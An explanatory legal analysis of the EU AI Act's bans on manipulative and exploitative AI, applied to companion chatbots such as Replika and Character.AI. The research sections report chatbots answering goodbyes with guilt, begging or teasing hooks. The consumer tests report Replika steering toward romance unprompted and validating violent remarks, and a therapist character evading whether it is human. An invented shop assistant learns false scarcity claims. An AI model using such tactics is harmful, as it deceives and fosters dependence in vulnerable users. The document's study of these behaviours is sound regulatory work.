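# AI products that may fall under the EU bans on manipulation and exploitation: companion chatbots, engagement-driven feeds and other cases

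## What Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the AI Act prohibit

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its rules depend on how much risk an AI system poses. Systems with little risk carry no duties, some others must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and "high-risk" systems, such as many that score people for credit, must meet a longer set of requirements. Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b), the exploitation ban, covers AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Either ban applies only if the system also distorts behaviour in a way that causes significant harm,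 or is reasonably likely to.

Neither ban names a product. Whether a product falls under Article 5 depends on how its design works and what it does to the people who use it. Chatbots that act as friends or partners, video feeds tuned to hold attention, games that time their rewards to the player and personalised offers for people in debt may each be covered.

The bans are wider than the Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed. The original text covered only subliminal techniques. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and vulnerability due to a person's social or economic situation. The proposal also required that a system aim to change behaviour, while the final text includes systems that merely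 have that effect.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended many other parts of the Act but left Article 5(1)(a) and (b) unchanged, as the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The regulation also added two neighbouring bans, on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These bans contain no condition about distorted behaviour or significant harm, so an authority has much less to prove under them than under the manipulation and exploitation bans.

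### The status of the Guidelines

The Act does not define "subliminal techniques", "deceptive techniques", "vulnerabilities" or "significant harm". Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), here called the Guidelines. The Commission published them on 4 February 2025 and adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento. Paragraph numbers cited here follow the February text and may differ in the adopted version.

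The Guidelines do not bind courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the European Commission describes the examples in the Guidelines as indicative. A company whose product resembles a harmless example can therefore cite that example in its defence, but the product could still be prohibited. If a product resembles a harmful example, an authority must still prove that it meets every condition of the ban.

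In paragraph 57 of its Guidelines, the European Commission says that authorities should read the Article 5 bans narrowly, because breaches interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines. Yet in paragraph 115 it calls for a precautionary approach where children or other vulnerable people may suffer significant harm and the evidence is uncertain. It does not explain how to reconcile the two. One way is to read the words of the ban narrowly (what counts as a technique, which groups are vulnerable) and apply precaution to the evidence, so that an authority can find harm to children reasonably likely without waiting for conclusive studies. A court might reconcile them differently.

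### The conditions side by side

The manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) forbids marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that applies subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to people and leads them, by design or in effect, into harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken. The exploitation ban forbids the same acts for an AI system that exploits a vulnerability listed in Article 5(1)(b) and so distorts behaviour in a harmful way. Each ban applies only if all of its conditions are met.

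| Condition | Manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploitation ban, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Means | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | Material distortion that appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | Material distortion |
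| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to the person, another person or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to the person or another person |
| Causation | A plausible link from the technique through the behaviour to the harm | A plausible link from the exploitation through the behaviour to the harm |

The European Commission numbers the first four rows as conditions and adds the causal link in a separate paragraph. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the link is a fifth condition. Counting it that way is clearer, because a case can fail on causation alone.

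The text of the exploitation ban, unlike that of the manipulation ban, does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. *Prohibited practices*, an online overview of Article 5 by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, nevertheless lists such a technique among the conditions of both bans. Under the text, a message can be true and open about its purpose and still exploit the situation of the person who receives it.

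### AI systems, providers and deployers

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after release, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The language model behind a chatbot fits this definition, and so does a recommender system, which chooses and orders the content or products each user sees. Software that emails every customer a discount on the first of the month probably does not, because it follows a fixed rule and infers nothing.

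Both providers and deployers can breach the bans. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so someone who talks to a chatbot at home for personal reasons is not a deployer. The same firm is often both provider and deployer, for example when it builds a chatbot and runs it in its own app.

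Placing on the market means making the system available in the Union for the first time, whether free or paid, including through a website or an API. Putting into service means supplying the system for its first use, either to a deployer or in-house. The European Commission reads "use" as covering any later use of the system, including unforeseen misuse. The Act applies to firms outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market or if people in the Union use its output. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 5. The Act does not cover research and testing before release, so a developer may experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory, but it does cover tests in real-world conditions.

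Each actor's responsibility for a breach depends on what it controls. Providers must not release systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and the European Commission expects them to build in safeguards, including in general-purpose systems. Deployers must not bypass those safeguards, and they cannot excuse a prohibited use by saying that the provider's terms of use ruled it out. The duty continues throughout the product's life, so a system that was lawful at launch can breach the ban after an update.

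### Three kinds of technique

Subliminal techniques influence people outside their conscious awareness. The classic cases are images shown too briefly to notice and words masked by other sounds. In paragraph 65, the European Commission also includes misdirection, where a system draws attention to one thing so that the person overlooks another, and "temporal manipulation", where a system alters the user's sense of time and so causes impatience or dependence. On that reading, a technique can be subliminal even if everything on the screen is visible, as long as the person is unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effect on their decisions.

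Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence or control behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or situational pressures. According to Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the ban also covers cases where people notice the attempt but cannot resist it. The European Commission's examples include a system that writes highly persuasive messages tailored to a person's data or individual vulnerabilities, and background sound or imagery that raises a user's anxiety enough to change their behaviour.

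Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and changing their behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. It distinguishes deception from hallucination, the tendency of generative AI to produce false statements by accident. Hallucinations may fall outside the ban, in particular where the provider has told users about the problem, has built in safeguards and does not offer the system for sensitive fields such as health, education or elections. A label telling users that they are talking to an AI lowers the risk of deception, but the Commission warns in a footnote to its Guidelines that some systems may deceive people despite the label, and those can still breach the ban. A system may also combine techniques, for example by making a user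 anxious and then giving them false information.

### Why nobody has to intend it

In paragraph 69, the European Commission says that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. Its reason is that a system can learn manipulative behaviour in training. The training data may contain many instances of manipulation, or the system may learn it from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well, so the model learns to flatter or pressure people if that earns good ratings. The Commission applies the same reasoning to deception in paragraph 73.

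Under the text of the Act, intent to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary, as the Commission concludes in paragraphs 76 and 83, because both bans apply where a system has the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour. The wording gives the Commission less support on the technique itself. "Purposefully" stands directly before "manipulative", and a provider could argue that a habit a model acquired by accident has no purpose. The reply is that the word describes the technique as seen from outside, not anyone's state of mind. That reading suits the protective aim of the ban, but the instruction to read Article 5 narrowly favours the provider's, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

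Even on the broad reading, the European Commission does not treat a system as deploying a purposefully manipulative technique if the manipulative behaviour is merely incidental and the provider has taken appropriate measures against significant harms that are reasonably likely. So the provider's precautions matter, even though nobody needs to have planned the manipulation.

### Whose vulnerabilities count

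The exploitation ban depends on whose vulnerabilities are exploited, rather than on the techniques used. The European Commission understands vulnerability broadly, as any cognitive, emotional, physical or other susceptibility that affects how someone decides or behaves. But the susceptibility must result from belonging to one of three groups.

Age covers children (everyone under 18) and older people, who may have reduced cognitive capacity or struggle with complex technology. Disability covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. A specific social or economic situation includes extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and it may include temporary circumstances such as unemployment, over-indebtedness or migration status.

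Loneliness and personal grievances do not count as vulnerabilities under Article 5(1)(b), since anyone may experience them. The European Commission adds in paragraph 109 that exploiting them may still breach the manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a). That ban covers a product that exploits an adult's loneliness only if the product uses a banned technique.

The European Commission interprets exploiting a vulnerability as objectively making use of it in a harmful way. An app does not exploit blind people merely because they cannot operate it. Nor does a model automatically exploit poor people if an unnoticed bias in its training data disadvantages them. But a company does exploit them if it knows of unlawful discrimination and the likely significant harm and does not correct the problem. A system can also fall under the ban by targeting people through a proxy for their vulnerability. A postcode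 can be a close enough proxy for poverty, but a customer's phone model, the size of their city or how much they travel generally cannot.

### Material distortion of behaviour

Both bans require a substantial effect on behaviour, meaning that people act or decide as they otherwise would not have. A slight nudge is not enough. To interpret this requirement, the European Commission uses concepts from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, in paragraphs 80 and 81 of its guidelines.

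Under EU law on unfair commercial practices, authorities judge a practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. They need to prove only that the practice could change a typical consumer's decision, not that it changed the decisions of some percentage of customers. In *Compass Banca*, decided in November 2024, the Court of Justice held that the concept of the average consumer allows for cognitive biases. Under the AI Act, the European Commission applies the test to the average individual within the group that the system targets.

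This test is harder to apply to personalised systems. A system that finds each user's particular weakness may have no effect on the average member of the group but still seriously harm the few on whom it works. In such cases, the European Commission allows authorities to look at specific individuals instead. This matters because most of the products at issue under these bans adapt to the individual user, and a strict average-person test would miss much of what they do.

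The manipulation ban also requires that the distortion appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that an informed decision requires knowledge of the available options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. Few people who scroll through a feed or talk to a chatbot could say how it affects their behaviour. If that ignorance alone met the condition, the condition would exclude almost nothing. The more sensible reading is that the technique itself must substantially reduce the person's ability to decide.

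Unlike the manipulation ban, the exploitation ban does not require that the AI system appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission calls this the only noteworthy difference in how the two bans treat distortion (guidelines, paragraph 113). It explains that the vulnerabilities of children and the other protected groups already reduce their capacity to make informed decisions. An authority acting to protect a ten-year-old therefore does not have to establish how well the child would have decided without the product.

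Both bans can apply before the effect has occurred. The system only has to be capable of producing it, based on an objective assessment that draws on scientific knowledge and the system's known real-life effects. Paragraph 84 mentions addiction-like behaviour in this context. A system can still fall under the bans if a habit takes months to form and the harm takes even longer.

### When harm is significant

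Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the kinds often mix: compulsive use leads to lost sleep, and lost sleep to illness. Whether the harm is significant depends on the case. The European Commission takes five considerations from other areas of EU law:

- how severe the harm is, judged by objective and observable effects;
- the context, and whether many small actions add up;
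- how many people it affects, and how intensely;
- how vulnerable those people are, since harm that an adult could shrug off may be significant for a child;
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

Injuries, deaths and serious effects on health count as significant harm under Article 5(1)(a) and (b), but bruises and passing discomfort normally do not. Short-lived effects can qualify if they recur often.

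The third consideration has to be read with paragraph 91, where the European Commission says that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. Scale adds weight to a serious harm but does not seem to make a trivial one serious. On that view, a system that tricks a million people out of one euro each would probably not meet the condition, although the total loss is large.

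This threshold is a large part of why ordinary commerce falls outside Article 5. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no similar threshold. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, uses a different test, restricting automated decisions with a "significant effect" on people. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of political targeting, where profiling could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm.

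Both bans cover harm to people other than the user, so a chatbot that encourages a user to attack someone can meet the harm condition through the victim's injuries. Only the manipulation ban mentions harm to groups, but the European Commission wants authorities to read the two bans consistently and points to recital 29, which refers to group harms for both.

### The causal link and the provider's precautions

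The last condition is a plausible causal link between the others. The technique or exploitation must plausibly have distorted people's behaviour, and that behaviour must plausibly have harmed them or be reasonably likely to harm them. It is not enough that people who use a product heavily are also unwell.

In paragraph 94 the European Commission says that an authority applying this test should ask whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent or reduce it. The Commission encourages measures such as clear information about what the system can and cannot do, user controls, compliance with other relevant laws, and professional standards for safe design and testing. A system's opacity may also affect the conclusion about causation, though the Commission does not say in which direction.

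The bans do not cover harm caused by factors outside the system that the provider could not reasonably foresee. If a user becomes depressed after a bereavement that the provider could not have known about, that harm is not linked to the product. But a provider with enough users can be fairly sure that some will go through a crisis, even if it cannot know which ones. If its product predictably makes such crises worse, it is hard to treat the added harm as unrelated to the product.

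Safeguards are relevant to whether manipulative behaviour was merely incidental, to causation and to the likelihood of harm, but they are not a complete defence. Their role under the manipulation and exploitation bans rests on the Commission's interpretation, not on the text of either ban. By contrast, the two bans added to Article 5 in 2026 expressly refer to "reasonable and adequate" safeguards for systems not meant to produce the forbidden material.

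### Lawful persuasion

The bans do not cover most advertising, recommendations and advice, although all three are meant to change what people do. The European Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by the method used. Persuasion is transparent. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it gives people relevant and accurate information, explains the system's purpose and how it works, and leaves them able to weigh the matter and choose. Manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

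In its examples, a system that recommends products by a transparent method, with preferences and controls that users can set, counts as persuasion, while one that secretly infers shoppers' emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy counts as manipulation. Consent can change the classification, so a language course may use subliminal techniques if learners know about them and freely agree. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Compliance with data protection and consumer law makes it more likely that a practice counts as persuasion, but does not prove that it does.

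By these standards, much commercial software is not clearly persuasion, because it explains little about its objectives. Article 5 does not necessarily ban such software, because both bans exclude manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. A wide range of influence is neither open persuasion nor banned manipulation, and only other laws regulate it.

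### When both bans seem to apply

A single product may use deceptive techniques on everyone and do particular damage to children. Under paragraph 125, authorities should look for the dominant aspect in such cases. If the exploitation works regardless of anyone's specific vulnerability, the manipulation ban takes precedence, and authorities consider the effects on vulnerable users when assessing distortion and harm. If the system targets one of the three protected groups or aims to exploit its vulnerabilities, the exploitation ban applies instead. Authorities can consider vulnerabilities that Article 5(1)(b) leaves out, such as loneliness, only under the manipulation ban.

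This rule matters in practice because the exploitation ban does not require the authority to prove either a banned technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. A provider will therefore tend to argue that its product treats all users alike.

### An invented shopping assistant

Suppose an online furniture shop in the EU builds a chat assistant that recommends products and offers payment in instalments. The shop trains it to increase completed sales. The assistant learns to tell customers, falsely, that only two items remain and that the price will rise at midnight, because they then buy more. Nobody at the shop planned this, but the shop has received complaints for months and changed nothing. Some customers hurry into credit agreements for several thousand euros, cannot keep up the payments and fall behind on their rent.

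The manipulation ban probably applies. The assistant is an AI system because it infers its replies from what customers write, and the shop is both its provider and its deployer. The false warnings are a deceptive technique. The ban can apply even though the shop did not intend them, and after ignoring complaints for months, the shop can hardly call them incidental. Under such pressure, a reasonably careful customer could well sign an agreement that they would otherwise have compared with others, postponed or refused, and the false information concerns facts they need to make an informed decision. Lasting debt and rent arrears are serious financial harm. It is plausible that the warnings led customers to sign and that signing led to the debt, and the shop could have foreseen this.

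Now change one fact at a time.

| Changed fact | Condition affected | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule shows every visitor the same false banner, with no AI involved | AI system | Outside Article 5, though consumer law still applies |
| The warnings are true, and the assistant sets out the full cost of the credit | Technique | Lawful persuasion |
| The shop's own tests show that the warnings do not change what customers buy or how they pay | Material distortion | Outside both bans |
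| The shop sells only phone cases for 15 euros and offers no credit | Significant harm | Outside both bans, though consumer law still applies |
| Customers could easily afford the instalments and fell behind only after an unforeseeable factory closure | Causal link | Outside both bans |
| The false warnings were rare errors, and the shop had tested for them, informed customers and corrected them quickly | Technique and causal link | Probably outside both bans |

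The case changes if the assistant tells the truth about stock and prices, but works out from customers' messages which of them are already over-indebted and presses the instalment plan on them in particular. The manipulation ban becomes hard to apply because the assistant no longer uses a deceptive technique. However, over-indebtedness may count as a specific economic situation, and the system deliberately uses it. If the offers lead these customers to take on debts they would otherwise have avoided, and the damage is serious, the exploitation ban can apply even though everything the assistant wrote was accurate.

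## Replika and other companion apps for adults

Replika is a chatbot app that gives each user one artificial character to talk to, as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor. Its maker, the US company Luka, advertises it as the AI companion "who cares". Other companion apps, such as Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, let users choose among many characters. In a joint 2026 report, the European consumer organisation BEUC and DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the Paris university SciencesPo, put Replika's total users at about 40 million and Character.AI's monthly users at about 20 million. They found no public figures for the EU alone.

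Companion apps are harder to judge than the furniture shop's false stock warnings, which did not benefit shoppers. Many users of a companion app want the attachment it produces, and some feel better for it, but the same attachment can leave a person dependent on the app. To apply the manipulation ban, an authority has to work out when a relationship the user wanted has become harmful, and whether the app's design made it so.

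### How the apps build attachment

Most features of companion apps copy things that friends do for each other. The app stores what its user tells it, so the character can remember a birthday or repeat a private joke. The character has a name, often a face and a voice, and it may type at a human pace. It mirrors the user's mood, which builds rapport quickly but can also confirm a distorted view. It answers at any hour, and some apps message the user without being prompted. When SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested Character.AI, the app sent reminder emails and follow-up messages after a period of inactivity.

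Replika also uses methods from mobile games. Users design an animated character, dress it and move it around a room. They collect coins and gems for logging in each day. Every message earns points that raise the character's level, and longer and bolder messages earn more. Some clothes and personality traits cost gems.

In the free version, the character can only be a friend, and users must pay to make it a girlfriend, husband, sibling or mentor. They must also pay for voice messages, selfies, "secret messages" and sexual content. The testers noticed that offers to subscribe became more frequent when the conversation turned emotional or sexual. The character seemed to have no information about these offers, so users saw its affectionate messages and the sales prompts on the same screen, with no visible connection between them.

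Most of this is visible to users, unlike a subliminal image. They see the avatar, choose its traits and know what they pay for, but they cannot see why the system produces one reply rather than another, or whether its developer trained it to keep conversations going.

### What the apps reply when users say goodbye

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) therefore studies the moment when a user is about to leave. Across three collections of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

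The researchers had the language model GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges it sent a goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative by their definition: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is marketed as a wellness companion and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", although GPT-4o wrote them.

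The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the character, which De Freitas and colleagues call "emotional neglect". These guilt-inducing replies therefore followed roughly 8% of all goodbyes on the five apps.

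An experiment then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. 1,161 US adults each talked for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot built on GPT-4. They then had to send a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After that, they could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: wishes the user a calm day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
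| Guilt: claims to exist only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complaint that the user has not given an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Role-play in which the character grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hint that the character has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did. The replies were assigned at random, so they caused the difference. Enjoyment did not explain it, and neither did guilt, even for the message written to make people feel guilty. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages, because people wrote back to protest, but not the extra time. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, participants repeated that they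 wanted to go, many of them politely.

The results may not fully reflect ordinary use, because participants were in a paid study, had talked to the character for only fifteen minutes and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not need a long acquaintance. Guilt might need one, since De Freitas and colleagues point out that people usually feel it towards someone they are close to, and no participant had talked to the character for months.

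In the final study, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated it. They found all five replies more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The begging and the arm-grabbing also made them more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. The hint did not, although it had kept people chatting longest. A company that tracks only complaints and cancellations could easily miss its most effective tactic. None of the studies measured psychological harm.

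### Loneliness and dependence over weeks and months

Several studies have found that companion chatbots help their users. In earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues, 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over a week. De Freitas and colleagues report that such conversations relieve loneliness because users feel heard. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) includes a research overview, which says that the relief can be temporary. It adds that structured mental health programmes with an AI companion have also reduced anxiety and improved well-being, especially among people who were lonelier or had less support.

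*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, includes a survey of student users of Replika in which 3% said the app had helped prevent suicide. Nobody can check such reports against what would have happened without the app, but if even a few are right, the benefit is large. The review also covers a trial in which talking to a random human peer reduced loneliness more than talking to a supportive chatbot did. The chatbot is the worse choice for someone who has such a peer available, but many lonely people do not.

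*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a group that chatted daily with Replika to one that played word games. The review reports no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, based on 183 participants over 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This is evidence against the idea that companion apps are addictive in general. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion themselves, because the researchers assigned participants to Replika.

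The largest trial is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary only how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship, which it does by joking, showing emotion, claiming experiences of its own, confiding in the user and signalling that it cares about them. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to this behaviour (a "steering vector"), and added or subtracted it in measured amounts to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each, for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. They also assigned half the topics, with some people discussing personal and emotional matters and others UK politics.

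At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. After 20 sessions the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness at the end of conversations than the other users, and their sadness grew faster. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, while the warmest put some people off. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, so memory may matter less to attachment than its prominence in companion apps suggests.

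Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from research on addiction. About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who also talked about emotional matters, as users of companion apps do, it was one additional person for every 11. The pattern, which is based on ratings over four weeks, is a warning sign rather than a diagnosis of dependence.

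The relationship-seeking versions neither improved nor worsened emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than a separate group that had used the AI only once. The researchers interpreted this as a missed benefit rather than direct harm.

Studies of people who already use companion apps are less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people accounted for the link. The result held without the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. Almost two thirds of the original group did not return, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. A survey also cannot rule out that some change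 in a person's life led to both more use and lower well-being. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. It cites work in which people with small social circles were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and such use was associated with lower well-being.

These findings are compatible. A conversation with a companion can relieve loneliness for a while, a month of moderate use has little effect on the average person, and people who rely on a companion for a long time tend to do worse. It is still unclear how much of this last finding the apps cause. A trial that randomly assigns some users to take a break would help to answer that. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested a two-week break of this kind with ChatGPT users. An app that is harmless on average could still fall under the manipulation ban, because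 authorities may assess the effect on specific individuals where a system adapts to each user.

### Tests of Replika, Character.AI and My AI

In December 2025 and January 2026, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested three products over six weeks, in sessions of about 30 minutes. The testers invented a vulnerable user for each. "Mark", who wanted a girlfriend, used Replika. "Maya", who needed advice about her mental health and a violent relationship, used a therapist character on Character.AI. "Anna", a minor, used My AI, Snapchat's chatbot.

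At first, Replika questioned Mark's more dangerous opinions. Once the conversation became personal, it flirted, proposed dates and hotel stays, and steered towards a relationship, even though the app was still set to "friend" and Mark had not asked for this. When he said that he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings. But when he talked about suicide, it dropped the intimacy and referred him to helplines.

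The therapist on Character.AI responded sympathetically and recognised that Maya was describing abuse, but often gave her no details of services that could help. It promised to keep her secrets despite signs of serious danger, and presented itself as adequate support. It was evasive about whether it was a real professional, although a small notice below the text box identified it as an AI. My AI was the most cautious. It refused romance with Anna and referred her to trusted adults and helplines, though it sometimes broke off abruptly when she was in distress.

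The tests show what the products can do but don't measure how often they do it. The testers used one invented person per app and no fixed script, so Replika may have behaved differently from My AI because of its design or because Mark behaved differently from Anna. Two observations still matter for Article 5. Replika moved the relationship towards romance, which Luka sells, without the user asking for it. Its response to suicidal talk also shows that Luka can make the character step out of its role.

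SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC go further and argue that AI companions breach the manipulation ban because of their design and functions. Their own tests cannot establish this, because no real users took part and so nobody could be harmed. They rely on lawsuits and news reports for evidence of harm, including the case of a 30-year-old Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after an AI companion reportedly encouraged him to sacrifice himself for the climate.

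### The Italian fine and the American complaint

In May 2025 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had fined Luka 5 million euros over Replika, under the GDPR rather than the AI Act. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC list three grounds: Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, which Article 6 of the GDPR requires; its privacy policy did not inform users properly; and it did not check users' ages well enough to keep children out.

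The Garante did not have to show that Replika had manipulated anyone or made anyone ill, because processing personal data without a legal basis is a breach whatever the effect on users. The fine therefore offers little help to an authority that wants to apply Article 5. It establishes that Luka handled intimate data unlawfully, but not how the conversations affected people.

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Replika. They accuse its developer, Luka, of deceptive marketing and of encouraging users to become emotionally dependent. These are allegations under US law, but they could matter in an EU case because the manipulation ban takes account of what a provider could reasonably foresee. Since the complaint, it would be hard for Luka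 to argue that nobody had foreseen the risk of dependence.

### Two companion apps in the Guidelines

The European Commission's Guidelines give two examples of companion apps for adults, one that falls under the bans and one that does not. The app in paragraph 88 imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions, and uses emotional cues to influence how users feel and think. It makes them emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may cause significant harm, such as suicidal behaviour or danger to other people. The app in paragraph 134 is also human-like, uses "affective computing" (technology that detects or simulates emotion) and makes users more engaged. It falls outside the bans because it does not use other manipulative or deceptive practices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency.

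Both examples involve a human-like character, simulated feelings and greater engagement, so these features cannot decide a case. The examples differ in what else the app does and in what happens to its users. The European Commission lists the second example among systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, not among its examples of lawful persuasion, so the listing does not amount to approval. An app of this kind may still be manipulative in some respects and breach consumer law.

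The two paragraphs leave unclear whether dependence is itself a harm or only a step towards one. In paragraph 88, it is a step towards harm such as suicidal behaviour, while paragraph 134 lists unhealthy attachment and dependency alongside serious harm as things a lawful app must avoid. If dependence is itself a harm, an authority could act against an app whose users cannot cut down their use, even if none of them is suicidal. Otherwise, the authority has to show what the dependence leads to.

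Dependence can probably be a significant psychological harm when it is severe and lasting, for example when someone loses sleep, work or friends and still cannot stop. Missing a character when the app is offline would not be enough. This reading fits the Guidelines' definition of harm, which covers mental health and emotional well-being, and the requirement that the effects on each individual be material. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC object that such a threshold tolerates manipulation below a certain level. It does, but the threshold is in the text of Article 5, so only the legislature can remove it.

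The Guidelines do not list the facts that place a real app nearer to one example or the other. The evidence on companion apps suggests these:

| What to look at | Closer to paragraph 88 | Closer to paragraph 134 |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants to leave | The character begs, blames or holds something back | The character says goodbye |
| The user mentions friends or family | The character presents itself as enough, or runs them down | The character encourages the contact |
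| The user is in distress | The role-play goes on, or an offer to subscribe appears | The character drops its role and points to help |
| Some users show signs of compulsive use | The provider knows and changes nothing | The provider looks for such signs and adjusts the design |
| The relationship deepens | The app pushes for it, and the next step costs money | The user sets the pace |

On these facts, the products fall in between. Replika provides helplines when a user mentions suicide, but it has also pushed users toward romance and answered some goodbyes with begging or blame. Flourish produced no manipulative goodbyes, which shows that a companion app can do without them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the colder versions as no less helpful and came to like them better over the month. Both findings make it harder for a provider to argue that pressure is an unavoidable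 part of a product people want.

### Why loneliness counts under one ban only

Lonely people are the most obvious customers for a companion app, but the exploitation ban leaves loneliness out because it is not a "specific" social or economic situation. In paragraph 109, the European Commission explains that such a situation means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group.

A lonely person may belong to a protected group for another reason. Suppose an app targets widowed people over 80 and takes advantage of their reduced ability to judge what the character is. Their age brings them within the exploitation ban, and loneliness makes the harm worse. The same could hold for a user whose long-term depression amounts to a disability. But the app would have to exploit the vulnerability that comes from age or disability, and having some lonely users who are old or ill is not enough.

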